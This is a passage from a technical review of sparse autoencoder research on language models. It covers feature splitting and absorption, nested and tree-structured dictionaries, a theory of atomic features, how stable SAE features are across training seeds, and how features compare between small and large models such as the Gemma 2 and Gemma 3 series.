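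Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and found more absorption in those with larger dictionaries or fewer active latents. SAEs they trained themselves on two other small language models also showed absorption. They probably underestimated how common absorption is, because they counted a case only if the general latents were completely inactive and one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer.

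### Training dictionaries to nest

Ordinary SAE training gives no reward for keeping general latents intact. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, added one. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries, each made up of the first m latents of the whole. Training minimises the sum of their reconstruction errors:

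loss = the sum, over all the chosen sizes m, of ‖x − (b + f₁(x)d₁ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ)‖²

The full loss also includes a small term that discourages latents from becoming permanently inactive. In the main experiment, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the five sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activations on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to the full 65,536.

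To see why this discourages absorption, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. For the word "short", the activation is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1. If the "starts with S" latent is active, the smallest dictionary reconstructs one of them and has a squared error of 1. If the "short" latent has absorbed the S direction, the smallest dictionary reconstructs neither and has a squared error of 2. Absorption still improves sparsity, but it now makes the smallest dictionary's reconstruction worse.

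Bussmann and colleagues compared this SAE with a standard one of the same size. Both had an average of 40 active latents per token.

| | Standard SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE also showed less composition than a standard SAE. In a separate comparison, meta-SAEs explained 42% of the variance in its directions, compared with 55% for the standard SAE. Training with five nested dictionaries took about 50% longer.

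The two percentage points of variance are a practical counterpart of rate loss, but they measure extra error for a fixed number of active latents rather than extra bits for a fixed error. Identifying which 40 of the 65,536 latents are active takes up to about 480 bits in either SAE, plus the bits needed for their strengths. However, some latents are active much more often than others and so take fewer bits to identify, which means the two SAEs may not use the same number of bits.

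Another experiment measured how much nesting worsens reconstruction at each dictionary size. Bussmann and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents and compared each of its five nested dictionaries with a separately trained standard SAE of the same size and sparsity. The standard SAEs explained more of the variance. The researchers also replaced the language model's activations with the reconstructions and measured how well it predicted text. On this measure, the Matryoshka SAE's disadvantage shrank as they used more of its latents.

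Changing how much weight each dictionary gets in the loss can also shift the drawbacks of nesting between stages. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the larger dictionaries more weight, the language model predicted about as well from the full reconstruction as with a standard SAE, but absorption increased.

This nesting holds only within a single SAE. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee the same features in another training run or at another level of sparsity. One researcher's small dictionary need not be contained in another's large one, just as separately designed codes for a Gaussian source need not be nested.

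### Giving each latent a parent

A Matryoshka SAE does not record which narrow latents belong to which general one. Researchers usually work this out afterwards by checking whether the narrow latent is active only when the general one is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test can link unrelated latents. In one of the paper's SAEs, a latent for words such as "today" and "morning" was also weakly active on political words such as "Republican", so a separate latent for these political words passed the test as its child.

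Cao and colleagues add a second condition. They train a linear probe to detect when the child latent is active and treat the probe's direction as the child's concept. The parent's and child's directions must both align with the probe's, so that the parent supplies part of the concept and the child adds the rest. The political latent failed this test, while latents for more specific expressions of time passed.

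Their Tree SAE builds the parent-child relationship into the dictionary. Most narrow latents have an assigned parent, and the SAE sets a child's activation to zero whenever its parent is inactive. The "short" latent therefore could not activate in place of an inactive "starts with S" parent. The loss adds up reconstruction errors at several levels, as in a Matryoshka SAE. Every few thousand steps, training also moves permanently inactive children to parents that are often active or whose inputs are poorly reconstructed.

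On layer 5 of GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs with about 24,600 latents had splitting and absorption rates close to those of Matryoshka SAEs, and they reconstructed the activations better than Matryoshka or standard SAEs. But Cao and colleagues report that more of the Tree SAEs' latents are never active. Some of the assigned pairs also fail the second condition, so a latent's place in the tree does not prove that it is a meaningful refinement of its parent.

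A nested dictionary can reconstruct better than a standard SAE even if nesting causes some unavoidable loss. Rate loss compares a nested code with the best possible code, so it can't be negative. A standard SAE is only the result of one training method, and a different architecture can improve on it despite an extra constraint. For the same reason, the two percentage points that Matryoshka SAEs lose relative to one standard SAE don't measure the unavoidable loss from nesting.

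### Decomposing weights instead of activations

Splitting, absorption and composition all depend on inactive latents contributing nothing to the reconstruction. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, remove this freedom by decomposing a model's weights. They express each weight matrix as a sum of simple components, each of which reads one direction from the activations and writes another. Only a few components should be necessary for any input, and the others must be removable in any combination, including combinations chosen by an adversary to damage the model's output.

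That requirement penalises splitting. Suppose a decomposition replaced one general component with three narrow copies and marked only one copy as necessary for each input. The output would be correct with the other two removed. But training also tests cases where the other two stay on, and the three copies together would then produce three times the intended output.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They repeated the decomposition at four sizes, the largest with eight times as many available components as the smallest. Each run used between 6,500 and 7,000 components, with about the same sparsity and accuracy. For comparison, they trained transcoders, which resemble SAEs but reproduce what a layer computes instead of copying its activations. Transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents used nearly all of them.

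The researchers then looked for splitting directly, counting two components as a match if the cosine similarity between the directions they write exceeded 0.5. Only 2.7% of the components in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest. For transcoders that handle one layer at a time, 57.0% of the latents in the smaller dictionary had more than one match in the larger.

The comparison is less clear than these two figures suggest, because similarity between the weight decompositions was low overall. A component with no match counts as unsplit, just like a component with exactly one. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran their method with different random seeds, a component's best match in the other run had an average similarity of only 0.48 in the directions written, already below the threshold. The average for transcoders trained in the usual way was 0.81. We therefore can't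 tell from the 2.7% figure whether components stayed whole or were replaced by different ones in the larger decomposition.

The steady number of components in use is better evidence against splitting, since a method that split its components would use more of them when more were available. It doesn't show that the method finds the same components each time. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions and no single correct one. If so, two decompositions of the same model could share few components, and a low match rate between two different models would not by itself show that they compute differently.

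## Features that persist as the dictionary grows

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that representations have one correct decomposition. On their account, dictionaries differ because most are too small, or allow too few active latents, to recover it. Splitting and absorption would then be temporary as dictionaries grow, and a large enough dictionary would keep a small one's general features and add narrower ones.

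### One list of atoms

The theory starts from a postulate about a model's representation f(x) of a text x:

f(x) = Az(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + …, with M terms in all

Each a is a fixed direction, and each z(x) is the nonnegative strength of one feature. Peng and colleagues call these features atoms. M can be far larger than the number of dimensions, but at most K atoms are active in any one text. A headline about a Wimbledon final might activate atoms for tennis, England and championship matches. An SAE uses a similar equation to approximate the activations, whereas the postulate assumes that an exact list of atoms exists. It also requires any 2K of the directions to be independent by a safe margin, so that two different lists of at most K atoms can't add up to the same vector.

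If the texts are varied enough, the atoms are unique in a strong sense. Suppose every set of K atoms occurs together in some texts, with strengths in many different proportions. Then no exact dictionary can use fewer than K directions per text, and one with fewer than M directions in total must use at least 2K of them for some texts.

The theorem doesn't apply to the coloured shapes, because no object has two colours and because "blue" and "square" always have the same strength. The nine-latent dictionary describes every object exactly with one active latent, even though K is 2 if the atoms are three colours and three shapes. If some objects were faintly blue but very square, a single "blue square" direction could not reproduce them.

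### What a small dictionary has to recover

Real SAEs probably have fewer latents than there are atoms. Peng and colleagues' main theorem, the recovery principle, concerns such undersized dictionaries. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which atom i is active, and rank the atoms from most to least frequent. A dictionary with m latents recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m), where T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + …

T(m) is the total frequency of the atoms left over if each latent takes one of the m most frequent. A dictionary recovers an atom if one of its latents has nearly the same direction and is active on nearly the same texts. The constant C does not depend on m or M. The theorem covers every dictionary that allows K active latents per text and has an error within a fixed factor of the lowest possible.

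The proof first notes that a dictionary that keeps the m most frequent atoms and ignores the rest has an error of at most K × T(m), so a near-optimal dictionary can't do much worse. Misrepresenting an atom adds error in proportion to its frequency, so a near-optimal dictionary can't misrepresent an atom that is far more frequent than all the ignored atoms combined.

We must still show that a single latent represents the atom, rather than several together. Suppose K is 2. To reproduce texts about tennis and England, the dictionary needs two latents that span nearly the same plane as the tennis and England atoms. For texts about tennis and championships, it needs two latents that do the same for the tennis and championships atoms. The two planes meet only along the tennis direction, so the latent they share must point in that direction. This step fails if two atoms always occur together, so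 the theorem assumes that, for any two atoms, each sometimes occurs without the other.

If the frequency of the ith atom is proportional to 1/i², the tail T(m) is proportional to about 1/m, and the theorem guarantees the first √(m/C) atoms:

| Latents | Atoms guaranteed if C = 1 | Atoms guaranteed if C = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 64 | 6 |
| 131,072 | 362 | 36 |

If a dictionary is 32 times as large, its guaranteed list is less than six times as long. More generally, if feature frequencies fall with rank i as i^−s, where s is above 1, the list grows with dictionary size m as m^(1−1/s), so it covers a smaller share of a larger dictionary.

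Nobody knows the smallest C that works. The published proof gives a value above 10¹⁹ even when K is 2, which would guarantee nothing for any dictionary anyone could train. The theorem is informative about which atoms come first, but it can't be used to predict how many a real SAE will recover. In simulations with known atoms, Peng and colleagues' SAEs recovered a much larger share than the bound suggests.

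### Why a growing list is a nested description

The recovered atoms are the most frequent ones, so a larger dictionary recovers every atom that a smaller one does. Given the strengths of the 1,000 most frequent atoms, we can get those of the top 100 by deleting the other 900. The Markov condition therefore holds, because each unit of the rough description is also a unit of the detailed one. As models grow, skills ordered by frequency nest in the same way.

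The recovery principle is stronger in one respect than the classical theorems on successive refinement, which guarantee only that some optimal pair of codes nests. The principle applies to every near-optimal dictionary, so two dictionaries built independently would share the atoms that both are guaranteed to recover.

In another respect it is weaker, because it covers only those atoms. The small dictionary's remaining latents can be mixtures of several atoms, and a larger dictionary could discard them without contradicting the theorem.

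### Latents with a match at every larger size

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. Embedding models turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. For each model, the researchers trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million texts. These were TopK SAEs, which keep the k strongest latents for each input and set the others to zero. They used k = 32 for the four smallest sizes, 64 for the next three and 128 for the two largest.

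A latent counts as persistent here if its direction has a one-to-one match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every larger dictionary. In the 4,096-latent SAEs, 72.6% of latents were persistent for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron. Comparing activations instead of directions, with a correlation of at least 0.7, gave 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron.

Two unrelated directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions almost never have a cosine similarity above 0.1, so these matches are not due to chance. But a feature's direction can change and still have a similarity of 0.7 with the original. For example, a direction made of equal parts "pet" and "cat" has a similarity of 0.707 with each, so it would count as a match for either.

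The theory predicts that frequent latents persist more often than rare ones, and they did. In SAEs with 16,384 or more latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more frequent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one between 80% and 92% of the time. The association was weaker in the smallest dictionaries.

Another prediction is that SAEs trained on different texts should share the atoms that are frequent in both collections. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections and found that 26% to 59% of directions matched, depending on the pair. For principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variation, at most 15% matched, and typically about 1%.

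That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the ten pairs of collections had no datasets in common. PCA is also an easy baseline to beat, because components with similar variance can rotate into one another and so fail to match even when the underlying data are much alike.

Peng and colleagues also compared SAEs with k-means clustering, which assigns each text to exactly one cluster. As the number of clusters grew, the clusters only became smaller. Larger SAEs kept about as many broad latents as smaller ones and added many rare ones. Part of this difference follows from the methods. The average cluster size must fall in proportion to the number of clusters, whereas a text can activate up to 128 latents at once. But those latents need not be broad, and the pattern remained when the researchers fixed the limit on active latents (k) at 128 for every SAE size.

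### Parents that vanish and return

The theorem requires each atom to sometimes occur alone, which a child atom never does if its parent is always active with it. Peng and colleagues prove a second version for this case. If a family of a parent and its children is frequent enough, a near-optimal dictionary has one latent that is active whenever the parent is, and one for each child. General features that disappear as a dictionary grows should therefore return when it grows further.

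Their explanation uses a family of three atoms, "pet", "cat" and "dog". Suppose the directions are perpendicular, every strength is 1, and each text mentions a cat or a dog. The best dictionaries with one, two and three latents for this family are:

| Latents for the family | Directions | Active per text | Squared error | Is any latent active for all pets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly "pet", with some "cat" and "dog" | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
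| 2 | "pet + cat" and "pet + dog" | 1 | 0 | No |
| 3 | "pet", "cat" and "dog" | 2 | 0 | Yes |

Peng and colleagues call the mixed directions molecules. The middle row shows feature splitting, and the "pet" direction remains there as half of each molecule.

With fixed strengths, the third latent doesn't help, because the error is already zero and the third arrangement needs two active latents per text. It helps only when the strengths vary separately, for instance if some texts are mainly about pets and mention a cat in passing. A dictionary also can't use this arrangement if k, its limit on active latents, is too low. So whether the parent returns depends on the data and k as well as the number of latents.

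A real example comes from single words that begin with the letter A. For three Gemini SAEs, the table gives the share of words on which the latent for "begins with A" was active, separated by the first two letters:

| Latents | k | ab- | ah- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

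At the middle size, separate latents were active instead of the general "begins with A" latent on most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as". Each of their directions included some of the "begins with A" direction, as the molecular account predicts. At the largest size, the general latent was again active on almost all words beginning with A, and the narrower latents remained.

The largest dictionary also had four times as many active latents. When Peng and colleagues used k = 128 at every size, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. This supports the molecular account but weakens the evidence for the prediction about size. The parent never vanished when k was fixed at 128, so it could not return, and its return under the original settings may be due more to the higher k than to the extra latents.

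When two dictionaries are compared, the absence of a parent feature from the larger SAE may be an artefact of its sparsity setting. Chanin and colleagues' work supports this, since they found that absorption is more common when fewer latents are active.

### The same dictionary trained twice

Training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. If two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data with different seeds, learn different features, then some of the difference between a small SAE's features and a large one's is not due to size.

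Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how many latents two SAEs share. They trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single latent in the other SAE. The shared fraction was 42% for SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, and only 30% for SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

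Peng and colleagues ran the same kind of check for Gemini, using decoder directions alone, which is a looser standard. Their results can stand next to the persistence figures:

| Latents | Matched in an SAE of the same size with a new seed | Matched in every larger SAE | Number of larger SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 8 |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 5 |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 2 |

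The 512-latent and 32,768-latent dictionaries have about the same percentage in the last column, but the seed baseline shows that they lose directions for different reasons. The smallest dictionary is highly reproducible at its own size, so most of its losses come from the change in size. At 32,768 latents, nearly half of the directions have no match even in another dictionary of the same size, and moving to larger dictionaries raises that share by only six percentage points.

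These gaps measure the effect of size only approximately. A latent has to match in up to eight dictionaries to count as persistent but in only one to pass the seed test, which makes persistence harder, although larger dictionaries also make matches easier by offering more candidates.

Every comparison across scale needs a baseline for how much SAEs agree when only the seed changes. Suppose two models of different sizes represented exactly the same features, and a researcher trained an SAE with 32,768 latents on each. If SAEs of that kind agree on 54.5% of their latents across seeds, a match rate of 50% between the models would be close to the highest to expect. Without the baseline, the researcher might conclude that half of the features had changed.

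The baseline has to come from the same kind of SAE, because it varies widely. Leask and colleagues' figure of 94% came from much smaller dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a latent reappeared in another run about 75% of the time. In their main setting, a TopK SAE with k = 64, 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. For an older type of SAE that penalises total activation, similar to the one Bricken and colleagues used, the corresponding shares were about 80% and under 1%, but its reconstructions were worse.

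The amount of training data also matters. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. In one type of SAE, only 2% of latents met Paulo and Belrose's standard after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although the reconstructions were already close to the reference. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a dictionary's latents have settled.

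Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs agree less across seeds when more latents can be active, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Peng and colleagues' figures fit this pattern. The share of persistent directions in the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE fell from 72.6% to 58.7% when k rose from 32 to 128. A larger k therefore keeps parent features intact in small dictionaries but also makes those dictionaries less stable. In the theory, the right value of k is K, but nobody knows K for a real model.

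### Directions that change inside a space that doesn't

The latents that depend on the seed tend to matter less. In Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs, these unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and they responded more often to word fragments or punctuation. The researchers removed random sets of each kind, taking four unstable latents for every stable one to make up for the difference in frequency. Removing the unstable ones still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less.

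Individual unstable directions rarely reappeared in other runs, but the space they spanned did. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents also accounted for most of the variation among another run's. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, in which 80 features had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but a latent for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. Two dictionaries can thus contain compatible information about the same plane while using different directions to describe it.

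In a control experiment, the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that few latents were stable, which shows that high stability is not automatic. Automatically generated explanations of those latents could still score well, so an explanation that sounds convincing is poor evidence that a latent will reappear.

### What remains of the case against canonical units

Peng and colleagues' results answer part of Leask and colleagues' case against a complete list of features. An undersized dictionary would miss rare atoms and mix others even if the postulate were exactly true, so variation between dictionaries does not show that no stable features exist. General features can also persist as dictionaries grow, rather than being replaced by narrower ones.

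The results do not supply the list. About 30% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs failed to persist, as did more than half of those in the 32,768-latent SAEs. Individual failures are hard to count against the theory, because any such latent can be explained as a mixture or a rare atom. Comparing persistence rates with those in simulations is a stronger test. In one set of simulations where the postulate held exactly and k was correct, 94% to 96% of latents persisted by activation, at a stricter threshold of 0.8. The rates for real embeddings were much lower. Some of the gap may come from a wrong k or from the much larger number of features in real text, and some may be because the postulate is only approximately true.

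The evidence also comes from embeddings of whole texts. Peng and colleagues suggest next testing the predictions on the internal activations of language models, where Leask and colleagues found examples of composition and Chanin and colleagues found examples of absorption.

### Features that lie on a curve

The postulate gives every atom one direction, but some features seem to need several dimensions. For example, language models arrange the days of the week around a circle. Such a curve or surface is called a feature manifold. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements for ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved activations gradually from the average for one day towards the average for the next, the model's output probabilities also shifted smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the curve.

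An SAE can cover a circle with many latents, each active on a short arc, like tiles. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask when this would use up the latents that could have found new features. In their model, training divides a fixed number of latents among the features so as to minimise

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

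Here pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of latents assigned to it, and Lᵢ is the loss that remains. An ordinary feature needs only one latent, so if all features are ordinary, a larger dictionary adds the next most frequent ones, much as in the atomic theory. The loss on a curved feature may keep falling slowly, in proportion to n^−β.

Suppose a circular feature occurs in 10% of inputs and β is 0.1. Going from 1,000 to 1,001 latents on the circle lowers the average loss by about five millionths. A latent for an ordinary feature that occurs once in a million inputs lowers it by at most one millionth, so the extra latent goes to the circle. If frequencies fall as i^−s and every feature is curved in this way, the share of latents that find new features shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows, whenever β is less than s − 1. In one simulation with s = 1.5, a single curved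 feature with a small β took so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million found only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave like this, because nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes of the features. They also found a reason for optimism. SAEs tiled the surface when trained on points at a fixed distance from the origin, but when the distance varied, as it would if a feature could be weak or strong, the loss stopped improving after a few latents. However, *The Geometric Wall* (2026) reports that across 844 published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models, the shape of the activations at each layer predicts how quickly error falls as dictionaries grow. So curvature is relevant in practice, though this doesn't show that latents are accumulating on a few surfaces.

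Tiling would also make matches misleading. A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. If eight latents tile a circle evenly, every direction on the circle is within 22.5 degrees of one of them. Every latent in a second set of eight, rotated by any amount, would therefore count as a match for one in the first set, even if none had stayed the same.

As a check, Peng and colleagues repeated the comparison between training collections, but discarded any pair in which either latent had a second partner above the threshold, as neighbouring tiles would. The match rates hardly changed, from 26–59% to 25–57%, so few of the matched latents can be tiles on densely covered circles, at least in dictionaries of 16,384 latents.

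The postulate requires any 2K atoms to be independent, which rules out a circle centred on the origin. If K atoms add up to a point on the circle and another K add up to the opposite point, all 2K together add up to zero. The conflict can disappear if all the points also share a direction, such as one for "date", because the circle then no longer surrounds the origin.

Peng and colleagues reply that atoms can produce curves by being active in overlapping combinations. They recorded the activations of the twelve month-related latents in their largest Gemini SAE for all 366 dates, and found that they could recover the curved arrangement of the year from those twelve numbers alone.

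The same twelve latents could equally be tiles, each covering about a month of the circle. Bhalla and colleagues read such groups this way and suggest that SAEs disagree across seeds partly because there are many equally good ways to tile a surface. If the months are atoms, their latents should survive in a much larger dictionary, perhaps alongside new ones for particular dates. If they are tiles, latents for shorter stretches of the year should replace them, with boundaries that differ between seeds.

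## Matching features between small and large language models

Models of different sizes have different activation spaces, so researchers match their latents by what they respond to instead of by direction.

### Pairing latents by what activates them

Lan and colleagues developed a procedure for this with three steps:

1. Run the same text through both models and record how strongly each latent responds to each token.
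2. Pair the latents whose responses correlate most closely.
3. List the directions of the paired latents in the same order for both models, and compare the geometry of the two lists.

The third step is to test whether the relations between features carry over, such as whether "Monday" is close to "Tuesday" and far from "rage" in both models. Lan and colleagues used two scores. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between every two latents within each model, then compares how the distances rank in the two models. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each model's list of latents to its main directions of variation, finds weighted sums of coordinates that correlate across the two lists, and averages the correlations. Neither score requires the two models to have the same axes.

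Features that respond similarly do not necessarily have similar geometry. Lan and colleagues mention that a set of feature pairs with an average activation correlation of 0.6 can have an SVCCA score as low as 0.03.

The scores describe only a selected part of each dictionary. The researchers removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no word in common among their five strongest tokens, and cases where several latents had the same partner. This left 10% to 30% of the pairs, typically about 20%. With SAEs they trained themselves on 100 million tokens, only 2% to 4% remained, which they attribute to the quality of the SAEs. The share of pairs that remains is therefore a poor estimate of how many features two models have in common.

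### How one-to-one matching miscounts a split

Suppose that 10% of the tokens in a text are French. A small model has one latent for French. A larger model has two, "French news", active on 6% of all tokens, and "French poetry", active on the other 4%. Each latent has strength 1 when it is active.

| In the larger model | Correlation with the small model's "French" latent |
|---|---|
| "French news" | 0.76 |
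| "French poetry" | 0.61 |
| Sum of the two | 1.00 |

When a larger model cleanly splits a small model's "French" feature into "French news" and "French poetry", one-to-one matching pairs "French" with "French news". "French poetry" is left without a partner or paired with an unrelated leftover latent. A researcher would then wrongly count "French poetry" as unrelated to the small model, and would count "French" as preserved even though the "French news" latent misses 40% of French tokens.

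Pairing each latent in the larger model with its best match in the smaller one would match both descendants to "French". The sum in the last row would still be needed to confirm the split, because several latents can share a best match without adding up to it. Lan and colleagues mostly let several latents from the smaller model share a partner in the larger one, which would reveal features that merge rather than split. They report similar geometry scores when they reversed the roles, but they did not count families of latents.

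### Gemma 2 at 2 billion and 9 billion parameters

*Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) used the same procedure to compare several layers of Gemma 2 2B with several layers of Gemma 2 9B. Lan and colleagues had already compared these two models, with very similar results.

| Comparison | SVCCA | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues, best layers (14 and 19), one-to-one | 0.73 | 0.22 |
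| Son and colleagues, best layers, partners may repeat | 0.69 | about 0.20 |
| Son and colleagues, random pairs | 0.005 to 0.034 | |
| Lan and colleagues, layers 11 and 21, one-to-one | 0.70 | 0.195 |
| Lan and colleagues, same layers, random pairs | 0.009 | 0.0004 |

The similarity is far above chance, so the models share more than latents that respond to the same words. SVCCA can be high if a linear map relates the two sets of latents, even one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. RSA is stricter because it requires the distances between latents to rank alike, and by that measure the agreement is weak.

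Middle layers were the most similar by SVCCA. Scores were about 0.35 in early layers and averaged 0.37 for layer 39, the last layer of the larger model that Son and colleagues examined. Activation correlations, after filtering, instead peaked at 0.74 between layer 22 of the smaller model and layer 39 of the larger one, so the latents that responded most alike were not the ones whose directions were arranged most similarly.

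Differences between topics are harder to interpret. Son and colleagues combined latents for two topics at a time. "Emotion and time" scored 0.62 and "nature and people" 0.63, well above random pairings of the same latents (0.13 and 0.17). "Country and people" scored only 0.03, below its random baseline of 0.13. The researchers suggest that the models rarely group countries with people during training. But the two high scores compare layer 10 of both models, while the low one compares layer 10 of one model with layer 19 of the other, so the choice of layers may explain some of the difference.

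Lan and colleagues found that a topic's ranking can change from one pair of models to another. Latents for countries scored 0.72 between two small Pythia models, the second highest of six topics. Between Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B they scored 0.39, which was not significantly above chance. These tests used only 32 and 21 pairs of latents, so neither result is much evidence about which topics carry over between models of different sizes.

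Son and colleagues' scores don't support their conclusion that researchers can develop interpretability tools on the 2B model and deploy them "unchanged" on the 9B model. The two models' activation vectors have different numbers of dimensions, so a tool that uses directions needs at least a map from one model's activation space to the other's.

The results are also compatible with several accounts of how features change as models grow. The larger model might have refined the smaller one's features, or the two might share a common core and differ in everything else. Lan and colleagues used dictionaries of the same size for both models, so if the 9B model represents more features, its dictionary describes it more coarsely and could merge features that the model keeps separate. The comparison also lacks a baseline from a second 2B model trained with a different seed.

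### One dictionary for four models

Another approach avoids matching by training a single dictionary for several models. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (*SharedSAE*, 2026) trained one with 32,768 latents for Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each model has its own encoder, which computes how strongly each latent activates, and its own decoder, which gives each latent a direction in that model. The models use different tokenizers, so the researchers aligned the token sequences wherever all four had reached the same point in the text.

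During training, the 128 active latents are selected using all four models jointly half of the time, and using one model picked at random the other half. The loss also rewards each model's latents for reconstructing the other models' activations. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs for the four models.

Ognev and colleagues then selected latents separately for each model, and counted a model as using a latent if the latent was selected for that model on more than 0.1% of tokens.

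| Models that use the latent | Latents | Share of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 10,776 | 33% |
| Two or three | 1,650 | 5% |
| One | 1,144 | 3% |
| None, at this threshold | 19,190 | 59% |

Of the latents that at least one model used this often, 79% were common to all four. The group used this often by only one model is unreliable, because only 22% of its latents stayed in it when the researchers increased the sample from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens. Of the latents common to all four, 92% stayed in their group.

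The 79% is partly a product of the training objective. In an earlier configuration, removing the reward for reconstructing other models lowered the median correlation between models' responses from 0.87 to 0.70. A better test is to try the dictionary on a model it was not trained on. Ognev and colleagues trained a dictionary on three of the models, froze it, and gave the fourth a new encoder and decoder. On average, the fourth model's reconstructions explained 98% as much variance as those from its dedicated SAE.

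Shared latents were more similar across models in their meanings than in their effects on the output. A description that fitted a latent well in one model usually fitted it well in the others, and scores for how clearly the description identified the latent's inputs had correlations above 0.9 between models. Scores for the latent's effect on the output had correlations of only about 0.5.

This evidence all comes from models of nearly the same size, so it can't show what is specific to larger ones. Ognev and colleagues say they have not tested larger scales, but their method would suit such a test. A researcher could freeze a dictionary trained on several 1B models and attach a 27B model to it. If the large model refines the small ones, the old latents should fit it well but leave some of its activations unexplained, and new latents should account for the rest.

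### The same pattern at three sizes of Gemma 3

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, asked whether texts with the same meaning activate the same latents within one model. One comparison was between an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, which differ in language, script and wording. Karne measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of latents active for both texts divided by the number active for at least one.

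In Gemma 3 27B, the average overlap was 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. If each text activates 15 latents, two texts share about eight at 0.39 and three or four at 0.13. The overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. It was 0.73 when only the script of a Serbian sentence changed, 0.63 when an English sentence was reworded, and 0.50 between Serbian and Russian. Karne reports that the same pattern holds in the 1B and 12B models.

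The three models therefore organise their latents similarly, and each has some that respond to meaning across languages. But each comparison is between two texts in one model, so the 1B and 27B models could show the same overlap with entirely different sets of latents.

Karne also found that latents whose labels described a topic missed the same content in Serbian up to four times as often as in reworded English. Lan and colleagues paired latents that agree on English web text, so the two latents in a pair could cover different ranges of other languages.

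### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a broader idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as networks grow and become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different data or on different media such as text and images.

Huh and colleagues mainly compared models by the overlap between their nearest neighbours. They used 1,024 images with captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represents most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that a language model represents most similarly. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common. They found that language models that performed better shared more neighbours with vision models.

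The hypothesis is that large models resemble one another. Even if it is true, it does not imply that large models keep what small ones represent. If models approach a common representation as they grow, small models are furthest from it, and some of their features may result from limited capacity and disappear in larger models.

### Scores that rise with width

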